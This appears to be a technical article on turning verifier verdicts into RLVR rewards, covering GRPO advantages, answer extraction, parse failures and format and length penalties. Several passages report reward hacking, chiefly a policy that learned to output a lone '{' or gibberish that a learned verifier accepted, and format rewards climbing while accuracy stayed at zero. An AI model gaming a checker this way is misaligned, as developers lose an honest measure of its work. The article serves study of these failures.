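# Turning verifier verdicts into rewards for reasoning models: penalties for unparseable answers and for length

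## How a checked answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several attempts at each question, the program marks them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers use RLVR mainly for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, often thousands of words long, before they answer.

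The program returns a verdict of right, wrong, or perhaps no answer found, but the training algorithm works with numbers. Someone therefore has to decide what number to assign to each verdict, and how to treat responses that stop half-way or run on for too long. These decisions determine which behaviour the training strengthens.

### One turn of the loop

Training starts from a question paired with a stored correct answer, the reference answer. The policy, which is the usual name for the model in training, writes a response: the reasoning and the final answer together. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a small example. The question asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The response lists the primes, adds them one at a time and puts the result, 77, inside a typeset box, a convention that makes the answer easy for a program to find. The verifier pulls out the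 77, compares it with the reference answer and returns a reward of 1. Had the box held 75, the reward would have been 0. The verifier looks at nothing but the box, so a response that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled would also earn 1. (Verifiers also make outright mistakes, but the arithmetic below takes their verdicts as correct.)

The trainer samples a group of responses to the same question so that the algorithm can compare the better ones with the worse. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports training the model on 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or 512 responses per training step, for 10,400 steps.

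*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a training stage in which a checking function gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This function replaced the learned model of human preferences that was then the standard source of rewards. Lambert recalls that the team first planned to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards", but some tasks, such as writing code, have many correct solutions rather than a single true answer. The idea was older, and DeepSeek-R1 made it popular a few months after *Tülu 3*, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors.

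### The advantage formula

DeepSeek-R1 used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier practice relied on Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO drops the second network and uses the group's own average as the expectation. Each response gets an advantage:

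A = (r − mean) / (std + ε)

Here r is the response's reward, mean is the average reward in its group, and std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards (the square root of the average squared distance from the mean). ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The algorithm applies the advantage to every token (word or word fragment) of the response. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens and a negative one lowers it, with larger values in either direction having a stronger effect. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy, but this limit doesn't change the advantages.

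In a group of four responses with one correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 once and 0.0625 three times, which average to 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct response gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The table shows more groups, and its last column leaves out the division by the standard deviation, a variant discussed below.

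| Rewards in the group | Mean | Std | Advantages | Advantages without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.25, +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, −0.1 | −0.025 | 0.043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 | +0.025, +0.025, +0.025, −0.075 |
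| 1, 0, 0, −0.1 | 0.225 | 0.449 | +1.72, −0.50, −0.50, −0.72 | +0.775, −0.225, −0.225, −0.325 |

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the advantages GRPO computes, because the mean shifts by the same amount. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change them either, apart from the small effect of ε, because the standard deviation scales in proportion. Rewards of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong are therefore equivalent to 1 and −1, or 10 and 0. With only two outcomes, the choice of values doesn't matter as long as correct answers score higher. With a third outcome, such as a lower reward for an unreadable answer, the designer has only to choose the size of the gap between wrong and unreadable relative to the gap between correct and wrong.

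A group of responses with identical rewards produces no update, because every reward equals the group mean. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G responses is unanimous (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a group of eight, that is under 1% on a question the policy solves half the time and 66% on one it solves one time in twenty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a handbook built around failed training runs, lists the spread of rewards within groups among the first things to check when the reward is stuck at zero, along with the answer-extraction code and the format reward.

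A popular remedy is to discard such groups, as the algorithm DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization) does. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct response and at least one incorrect one. Gupta and Joshi describe the same filter as removing groups whose responses all have the same reward. The two rules are equivalent when rewards are only 0 or 1, but they can differ once there is a third value. For example, if all four responses in a group are wrong and one also loses 0.1 for being unparseable, the first rule discards the group and the second keeps it. The choice of rule therefore determines whether the policy learns about formatting from questions it cannot solve.

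That group of four wrong responses is the fourth row of the table. Its rewards differ by only 0.1, yet its advantages are the same as in the second row, where the difference is between a correct and a wrong answer. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a small gap count as much as a large one when it is the only gap in the group. In the last row, where a correct response is also present, the same 0.1 only moves one response from −0.50 to −0.72. A penalty meant to be mild therefore has a mild effect on questions the policy sometimes solves, but a strong effect on questions it never solves. Making the penalty smaller does not help until it is nearly as small as ε.

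### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a fix in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. A reward gap of 0.1 then produces advantages a tenth as large as a gap of 1 does, as the table's last column shows. The scale of the rewards also matters again, because doubling every reward doubles every advantage, much like raising the learning rate.

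The reason given in the Dr. GRPO paper for removing the division by the standard deviation is that it biases training towards questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy. Nearly all responses to such a question get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it inflates the advantages. This effect is easy to overstate, because an evenly split group gets the most weight with or without the division. Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards, the whole update from a group is a contrast between its correct and incorrect responses, multiplied by the standard deviation under GRPO and by its square under Dr. GRPO. For a group of eight with seven wrong and one right, the multipliers are 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 under Dr. GRPO, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 for an even split. The lopsided group therefore gets about 66% of the even group's weight with the division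 and 44% without it.

Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each response, so a long wrong response is penalized less per token than a short one. Liu and colleagues argue that this encourages wrong answers to grow longer. In their experiments, Dr. GRPO stopped incorrect responses from steadily lengthening while maintaining accuracy. Some of the length that a length penalty targets may therefore come from the algorithm rather than the reward.

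Whether to keep dividing by the standard deviation is less settled. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a study of a number puzzle called Countdown, found that the division generally hurt final performance. Bay and Yearick found some evidence for keeping it. In their controlled run, GRPO improved on the hardest questions where Dr. GRPO stalled, but the run simulated 6,000 questions, each with a single adjustable success probability, and used no language model. For a reward with several components, the case for dropping the division is stronger than either result suggests, because the division rescales the component sizes the designer chose by a different amount in each group.

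### When an added term changes the goal

Penalties for unreadable or overlong responses are a form of reward shaping, an old technique that guides the learner by adding extra rewards to the ones that define the task. Researchers have long known that these extra rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but forgot to penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, earning the reward on each lap.

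Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Assign every state a number Φ, called its potential, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Leaving a promising state now costs what reaching it paid, so riding in circles earns nothing, and the best policy with the extra rewards is also the best policy without them. They proved a converse too: an addition of any other form may change the best policy, unless one knows something more about the task.

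Text generation fits this picture. The state is the question plus the tokens so far, each new token is a move, and the process ends when the policy stops or runs out of tokens. With γ set to 1, as is natural when only the finished response earns a reward, the additions telescope over a whole response. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. The start is the question, which is the same for every response, but the end state can differ. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this difference can reverse the learner's preference. In his example, one end state is worth 0 and another 100, but their potentials are 1,000 and 10, so without discounting the shaped totals are 1,000 and 110, and the learner prefers the worthless state. Setting the potential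 of every end state to zero prevents this.

Format rewards and length penalties cannot meet the condition for potential-based shaping. With the end potential at zero, the shaping terms over a whole response sum to minus the potential of the question, which is the same for every response in the group. Format rewards and length penalties are meant to give different responses different totals. A term that did meet the condition, if added as one sum per response, would vanish when GRPO subtracts the group mean, so potential-based shaping can help only by moving credit between the steps within a response. *Length Value Model* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a direct length penalty changes what the policy optimises, whereas potential-based shaping changes only the signals along the way. Even a potential-based term loses its strict guarantee inside GRPO. *TACO* (2026) uses such a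 term to train models that call software tools, but applies it to whole groups with normalised rewards and so treats the theorem only as an argument for soundness.

A length penalty can make a short wrong response score higher than a long correct one. Suppose a correct response earns 1 and takes 8,000 tokens, a wrong one earns 0 and takes 200, and the designer subtracts 0.2 for every thousand tokens. The correct response then scores 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the wrong one −0.04, so the policy maximizes its reward by giving the short wrong answer. At these lengths, the ranking flips once the penalty exceeds about 0.13 per thousand tokens.

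If a correct answer scores 1 more than a wrong one and the added term can never exceed 0.1, no wrong response can outscore a correct one. A term that can vary by more than the gap removes this guarantee, but that doesn't prove it does harm. The guarantee protects a policy less when it rarely finds the correct answer. If the policy solves a question one time in twenty by reasoning at length, trying adds 0.05 to its average reward, so a penalty of 0.1 for the long attempt makes it better to give up at once.

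### The outcomes that need a price

The simplest scheme has two prices, one for correct answers and one for everything else. "Everything else" lumps together several kinds of response, and a designer who never considers them separately has still priced them, usually at zero:

- A correct answer that the verifier can read.
- A wrong answer that the verifier can read.
- An unparseable response, in which the verifier finds no answer it can interpret, although a correct one may be there.
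- A truncated response, cut off at the token limit, often before any answer. Lambert and colleagues already priced this one apart, with a penalty of 10 points, as large as their reward for being right.
- An abstention, such as "I don't know". Under a 0/1 reward it earns exactly what a wrong guess earns, and *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists reduced abstention among the side effects of this kind of training.
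- A response that is too long. This one overlaps with the others, since a correct answer can be too long as easily as a wrong one, and the designer has to say whether both should pay for it.

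## Extracting and checking the answer: where parse failures come from

A reward function can score an unparseable answer differently from a wrong one only if the verifier distinguishes between them. Most math verifiers are rule-based. They search the response for its final answer, standardize the notation and compare the result with the reference answer. A correct answer can fail at any of these steps.

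### One answer through three steps

Suppose the reference answer is 1/2 and a response ends with "The answer is 0.5." The verifier first has to find the answer, a step called extraction. A common rule, the default in retrain's *Reward Functions*, takes the contents of the last LaTeX `\boxed{}` command. Other verifiers look for a pair of answer tags, a phrase such as "the answer is", or the last number in the text. If the answer is boxed, the full stop is normally outside the braces and extraction drops it, but a rule that takes everything after "the answer is" returns "0.5." with the full stop included.

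The second step, normalisation, removes differences in writing that don't affect the meaning, such as spaces, units and trailing punctuation. The third step compares the two answers, usually by one of three methods. A string comparison checks whether the two texts are identical. A numeric comparison converts both to numbers and allows a small difference. A symbolic comparison subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the result simplifies to zero, so it can also match answers that contain variables, such as (1 − p²)/3 and (−p² + 1)/3.

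Depending on the verifier, the same correct answer can produce any of three results:

| Method | What the verifier compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| String, no normalisation | "0.5." with "1/2" | mismatch |
| String, after normalisation | "0.5" with "1/2" | mismatch |
| Numeric, no normalisation | "0.5." is not a valid number | no verdict |
| Numeric, after normalisation | 0.5 with 0.5 | match |
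| Symbolic, after normalisation | 1/2 − 0.5 = 0 | match |

Hugging Face's *Math-Verify*, a popular open-source verifier, combines all of these methods. It applies its extraction rules in order from the most specific answer format to the most general, and when a rule matches several passages, it tries the last one first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into an expression for SymPy, a Python algebra library. If the final answer is malformed, the verifier can therefore grade an earlier, intermediate result instead of reporting a parse failure.

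Math-Verify deliberately rejects some equivalent answers. If the reference answer is the inequality 1 < x < 2 and the response gives the interval (1, 2), it accepts the response. If the reference is the interval and the response gives the inequality, it rejects the response by default. This prevents a policy that was asked to solve an inequality from earning the reward by copying the inequality from the question. A programmer who passes the two answers to the comparison function in the wrong order reverses this protection.

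### Match, mismatch and no verdict

A verifier returns no verdict when it cannot parse the extracted text, crashes, or exceeds its time limit on a symbolic comparison. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.math_verifier*, which builds on Math-Verify, returns SUCCESS for a match, FAILURE for a mismatch and ERROR for everything else. Many reward functions return 0 for both FAILURE and ERROR, so a designer who wants to penalize parse failures has to distinguish them from wrong answers before setting the size of the penalty.

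The parser may also fail to read the reference answer, which is a fault in the dataset that the policy can't fix. CAMEL-AI's code reports ERROR in this case too. TRL, a Hugging Face library for reinforcement learning on language models, separates the two cases. Its accuracy reward function returns 0 when only the response is unreadable, but returns no reward when the reference answer is unreadable, so the trainer skips the example. Every response in a group has the same reference answer, so the trainer skips the whole group.

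Open-R1, an open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, once gave every response a reward of 1 when the program could not parse the reference answer. Lynnzake (2025), in *Fail to parse gold solution*, quoted the code, which includes a comment saying that the 1 is there to skip the example. Under GRPO, identical rewards produce zero advantages, so the example is effectively skipped, but the 1s still raise the average reward that developers watch during training. The developer lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*, replaced the 1 with no reward, since accuracy had looked high from the start only because the program could not parse the reference answers.

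Many of those reference answers may have been good, but the old code looked only for LaTeX in them, so it could not read a plain "6". NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.math_environment* avoids this by wrapping each reference answer in a box before parsing it. Running the parser once over all reference answers before training would find any others it cannot read.

Timeouts need a separate check because TRL disables its time limits when the reward function runs outside the program's main thread, where they would cause an error. A difficult symbolic comparison can then run with no time limit.

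### An audit with answers known to be correct

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured how often four rule-based verifiers fail by giving them rewritten reference answers instead of a model's responses. Xin started with 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic and the rest from mathematics datasets, then applied 43 transformations in 14 categories and collected 307,420 verdicts. Some transformations, such as adding a full stop, preserve the meaning by construction, so any rejection is a false negative and no human has to judge it. Others, such as replacing a number with its neighbour, change the meaning, so any acceptance is a false positive.

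For the main results, Xin counted only the answer forms within each verifier's declared scope. The audit also reports coverage, the share of inputs on which a verifier returns any verdict at all. Multiplying coverage by the acceptance rate among judged inputs gives the overall acceptance rate:

| Verifier | Coverage | Correct answers accepted, of those judged | Correct answers accepted, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
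| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 100% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Cascade: string, then numeric, then symbolic | 87.3% | 100% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 100% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions only | 100% | 53.8% | 53.8% |

The cascade accepted every correct answer on which it returned a verdict, but it returned no verdict on any set or unreduced fraction, so it needs a better parser. The string normaliser returned a verdict on every answer but needs a better comparison. If coverage isn't reported, a verifier that crashes on every wrong answer will appear to have a false-positive rate of zero.

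The 41-point spread partly reflects the choice of test answers. On answers from existing datasets alone, acceptance runs from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the string normaliser drops to 87.8%, just behind the cascade. Xin also found that the two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of 31,266 pairs, although 8,313 of those pairs are outside the declared scope of the plain-expression configuration. Even so, a developer who picks the wrong setting can lose a large share of correct answers.

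Whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the failures of Math-Verify's LaTeX configuration and 74.1% of those of its plain configuration. Both accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop, even though the documentation lists dots among the details that normalisation fixes. Xin concludes that the main problem is untidy strings, not difficult mathematical grammar. But the percentages depend heavily on the mix of tests. About half of the tests for the LaTeX configuration concerned whitespace and punctuation, and the configuration rejected 37.2% of these, almost the same rate as the 37.5% for sets. Xin acknowledges that real responses do not contain these variants in the same proportions. Stripping trailing stops and line breaks before parsing is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

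The audit also found that the cascade accepts some wrong answers when the numbers are large. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000. Of 1,287 answers that were off by one, the cascade accepted every one whose reference answer was 10,000 or more and none of the others, for an overall rate of 16.0%. The other three verifiers accepted none of the 1,287. The evaluator in HKUST-NLP's *(Math) Evalution* has a default relative tolerance of one part in a billion, which would move the threshold to about a billion. Comparing whole numbers exactly would remove the threshold.

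### Correct answers rejected in real responses

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on language model responses. They measured precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall, the share of correct answers that are accepted. GPT-4o provided the reference labels for correctness, which closely matched those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

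Three verifiers checked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's responses to questions from four mathematics datasets. Precision was at least 0.99 in every case, but recall ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. Recall was lowest for a verifier that relies mainly on string matching, on the Skywork-OR1 dataset. The two verifiers that parse LaTeX had recall between 0.86 and 0.95. On a dataset of general science questions, recall for the three verifiers fell to between 0.35 and 0.58. One rejected answer was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4.

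Recall was also lower for stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the questions that only strong models can solve, which have more complex answers that the rules misjudge more often. A fixed set of rules may therefore become less reliable as the policy improves.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems. They kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but that Prime Verifier, a rule-based verifier, had marked wrong. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct. The team checked 200 of them by hand and found one mistake.

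This 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it doesn't contradict the much higher recall in the other study. If 850 of 1,000 responses are correct, a verifier with a recall of 0.9 that never accepts a wrong answer rejects 85 correct responses and 150 wrong ones, so 36% of its rejections are mistakes. At the same recall, this share grows as the policy improves.

The most frequent cause was natural language in one of the two answers, ahead of formatting and notation. For example, one reference answer was "Any odd number of participants" and the response gave "odd". Some cases are debatable, because whether a rejection is a false negative depends on what the question asked for. The TinyV paper's list of error types counts 1.3% as correct when the reference answer is 1.27%. It also counts k < −5 as correct when the reference answer is the interval (−∞, −5), a kind of pair that Math-Verify rejects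 on purpose.

### What a second verifier gains and costs

False negatives waste training data by making groups look unanimous. Early in the GRPO runs of Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier found no correct response for 50% of the questions, whereas the language-model judges found none for only 35%. The remaining 15% of questions produced no update, although the policy had solved each of them at least once. (How different patterns of verifier error affect a whole run is a larger subject, treated later with the testing of rewards.)

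Both teams tried the same repair. A small language model re-examines the answers that the rules reject, while answers that the rules accept go straight through. Huang and colleagues call this a hybrid verifier. The following results are for policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B, a model without previous reasoning training:

| Training questions | Test | Rules only | Rules plus second verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
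| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | Average of six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | GPQA-Diamond | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Big-Math, selected for false negatives | HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 |
| Big-Math, selected for false negatives | Average of MATH, AMC and Olympiad | 49.5 | 49.7 |

The ten-point gain in the third row comes from a favourable test. Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected a correct answer, and they also chose training questions that produced false negatives. The average on the three ordinary benchmarks barely moved, but Prime Verifier graded them, so it could have missed improvements on answers it cannot parse. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, the average on those benchmarks rose by 1.6 points. Huang and colleagues' results are better evidence of a general benefit,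 though each of their mathematics averages comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so part of the 2.3-point difference may be luck.

The added training time depends on how much the second verifier writes. The one in the first row generates reasoning before its verdict and added 25.7% to training time. TinyV, a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters, outputs only "True" or "False" and added 6%. A variant that wrote an analysis before its verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71.

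A second verifier can also accept nonsense. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers, which raised its recall on rejected answers from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training iterations with this better verifier, the reward rose sharply while accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to output a single "{" or a long string of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. On the science questions, a policy trained with this verifier scored 35.9, down from 36.4 before training.

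The team tested many verifiers on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. Verifiers that write out their reasoning were the easiest to fool. Larger models were usually harder to fool, but could still be fooled. The unmodified version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted empty symbols such as "{" in 23.6% of cases, yet no policy had exploited this during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find the flaw. If so, a training run without exploitation is poor evidence that a verifier is safe with a stronger policy. xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of deceptive answer. In a training run with it, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's judgement.

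### Strict rules, fallbacks and second opinions

Lenient extraction finds more answers but can pick the wrong text. XTuner's checker for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has a strict setting that requires four hash signs followed by a number and a flexible setting that takes the last number in the text. The flexible setting extracts 2 rather than 18 from "She has 18 eggs left after 2 days". It can also reward a response that breaks off mid-calculation if the last number happens to equal the reference answer.

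A strict rule is easier to justify in training than in evaluation because the policy can learn the required format. Hugging Face recommends stricter Math-Verify settings for rewards, with repair of malformed operators turned off, so that the policy has to write valid LaTeX. TRL's reward function for reasoning models checks only the text after the reasoning ends, so a response with the correct 1/3 boxed inside unfinished reasoning earns 0. Strict rules leave the most correct answers unrewarded early in training, when the policy can solve questions but has not yet learned the format.

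Fallback rules can hide parse failures. According to Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, version 0.25 of TRL compared answers as normalised text whenever it could not parse them. This can give credit to a verbal answer that matches word for word, but it records every other parse failure as an ordinary mismatch. The documentation for version 1.3 instead describes skipping examples whose reference answers cannot be parsed. TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from PyTorch, uses symbolic comparison if Math-Verify is installed and plain string comparison otherwise. If the reference answer is 1/2, an answer of 0.5 can therefore receive a reward of 1 on one computer and 0 on another. Logging which method produced each verdict would reveal such differences.

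Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where rules already have high recall. Elsewhere, they recommend a second verifier for answers the rules reject, preferably one that gives its verdict directly. Limiting it to rejected answers saves time and prevents new mistakes on easy ones. On DeepScaleR questions, recall was 0.94 for the rules alone and 0.77 for the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model alone. Adding the model to the rules raised recall to 0.97 but lowered precision from 0.995 to 0.986.

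The designer must still decide whether to send unparseable answers to the second verifier. Sending them recovers correct answers written in words, such as "odd", which mathematical rules often cannot parse. But a lone "{" is also unparseable, and if the second verifier accepts strings like it, training will lead the policy to produce more of them. Withholding unparseable answers prevents this, but it also means treating some correct answers as parse failures.

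## Setting the reward for correct, wrong and unparseable answers

If a verifier distinguishes wrong answers from unparseable ones, the designer has to choose a reward for each of at least three outcomes. Published schemes range from rewarding only correct answers to scoring badly formatted answers far below wrong ones.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference answer and 0 in every other case. They left out a format reward to keep the scheme simple. They were surprised that even before training, the base model usually followed the layout described in the prompt, and training on correctness alone soon reinforced the habit. Their preliminary experiments also persuaded them that complicated rewards were unnecessary and might give the policy more to exploit.

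*DeepSeek-R1* describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero straight from a base model, using the sum of two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depends on the answer, and the format reward depends on whether the response encloses its reasoning in designated tags. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese, so for DeepSeek-R1 the team added a third term, the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. They accepted slightly lower performance to make the text more readable.

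Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, similarly add a format reward to the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer earns 1, and the format earns 1 if the response shows at least 100 characters of reasoning and puts its answer after four hash signs, so the total is 0, 1 or 2. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) gives 0.9 for the answer and 0.1 for the format on the Countdown puzzle.

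Other schemes include negative rewards. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives −0.5 when the program finds no answer to extract, and 1 minus a length penalty when the answer passes verification. Its rules list no value for a readable wrong answer, which presumably earns 0. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts 0.5 from a reward of 0 or 1 when a response departs from the pattern of one block of reasoning followed by one summary. Some responses closed their reasoning several times and repeated the same correct summary each time, and the team thought these deserved neither full credit nor none.

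*TinyLLaVA-Video-R1* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) has the widest reward scale. It trained a small model to answer multiple-choice questions about videos. A correct answer earns between 1.5 and 2, and a wrong answer earns between −0.5 and −1. Longer reasoning raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Any format error earns −2.

| Scheme | Correct, good format | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format | Wrong, bad format | Relative penalty |
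|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Ma and colleagues, before the length term | 1 | −0.5 | 0 (presumed) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mao and colleagues | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 to 2 | −2 | −0.5 to −1 | −2 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
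| *DeepSeek-R1*, if each part pays 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the rows for Hu and Ma, "bad format" means the program cannot find an answer. In the other rows, a response with bad format can still contain an answer the program can read.

To make the schemes comparable, the last column divides the reward gap between well-formatted and badly formatted wrong answers by the gap between correct and wrong answers in good format. GRPO's advantages depend only on such ratios. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's format bonus is twice as strong as General-Reasoner's penalty.

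### Adding, gating and deducting

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let f be 1 for good format and 0 otherwise. The designer can combine the two in three ways:

- Adding: R = c + w·f, where w is the size of the format bonus.
- Deducting: R = c − d·(1 − f), where d is the size of the deduction.
- Gating: R = c × f, so that only a correct answer in good format earns anything.

Adding a bonus for parseable answers and deducting a penalty for unparseable ones are equivalent under GRPO. The deduction formula rearranges to c + d·f − d, which is a bonus of size d minus a constant, and the constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. A penalty of 0.5 for an unparseable answer therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 0.5 for any answer the program can read, right or wrong.

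A format bonus or deduction below 1 ranks responses in the order most designers would want: correct in good format, correct in bad format, wrong in good format, wrong in bad format. At exactly 1, the two middle outcomes tie, as they do for Wu and colleagues. If two of eight responses solve the question but break the format, and the other six follow the format but get the answer wrong, all eight earn 1 and the policy learns nothing from the two correct answers.

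Several bonuses together can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose accuracy, format and language consistency are each worth up to 1, as they might be in DeepSeek-R1's later stage. A correct response without the format tags and with 60% of its words in the target language gets 1.6, while a wrong response with the tags and all its words in the target language gets 2.

Gating rules out both problems, since no wrong answer can earn anything. A plain 1-or-0 reward is already a gate when the verifier needs the format to find the answer, because the verifier can't match an answer it can't find. Multiplying by a format score matters when the format concerns something else. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) multiplies the accuracy reward by a format score that depends on the length of the final explanation and its proportion to the reasoning. The team had found that the model often stopped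 after a correct answer without explaining enough for a student. If the delimiter that ends the reasoning is missing, the format score is 0, and so is the reward.

Verma recommends gating because users of training libraries often report that the format reward climbs to 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero. A policy that cannot yet solve the questions can still earn the format reward by putting a number in a box. The total reward then rises without any gain in accuracy, so a developer who watches only the total can miss the failure.

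With this gate, however, a correct answer in the wrong layout earns nothing, and a group with no correct answers provides no training on format. This matters most early in training, when the policy may not yet produce the right layout or correct answers. Hu and colleagues' experience suggests that a clear prompt can solve the problem for a capable base model, but a weaker one may need a few worked examples first.

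A softer version gives the format bonus only to correct answers: R = c·(1 + w·f). A correct answer scores 1 + w in good format and 1 in bad format, provided the verifier can still read it, while every wrong answer scores 0. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that an easier reward counts only when a more important one reaches a chosen threshold.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that adding a format reward to the correctness reward often gave the best results, and that more complex conditional rules could reduce accuracy. Its example of a harmful rule required fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer, to stop the model from writing gibberish there, and led to early collapse. That rule concerns what counts as good format, not how to combine format with correctness, so the finding is better evidence against overly strict format checks than against gating.

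### Two groups of eight

Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a question, of which two are correct, four are wrong and two are unparseable. If correct answers earn 1 and both wrong and unparseable answers earn 0, the rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct responses then get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

If unparseable answers earn −0.5, the mean falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation rises to 0.545. The advantages are now:

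- correct: 0.875 / 0.545 = +1.61
- wrong: −0.125 / 0.545 = −0.23
- unparseable: −0.625 / 0.545 = −1.15

The penalty doubles the pressure against unparseable answers, as intended. It also reduces the pressure against wrong answers by 60%, because the unparseable answers lower the average reward, bringing it closer to the reward for a wrong answer.

A harder question might produce six wrong answers and two unparseable ones. If both kinds earn 0, every reward is the same and the policy learns nothing from the question. With the penalty, the mean reward is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.217, so after normalization the wrong answers get +0.58 and the unparseable ones get −1.73. The table adds a third scheme, with a penalty of only 0.01.

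| Group | Outcome | Unparseable = 0 | Unparseable = −0.5 | Unparseable = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct, 4 wrong, 2 unparseable | Correct | +1.73 | +1.61 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.23 | −0.57 |
| | Unparseable | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.59 |
| 6 wrong, 2 unparseable | Wrong | 0 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| | Unparseable | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

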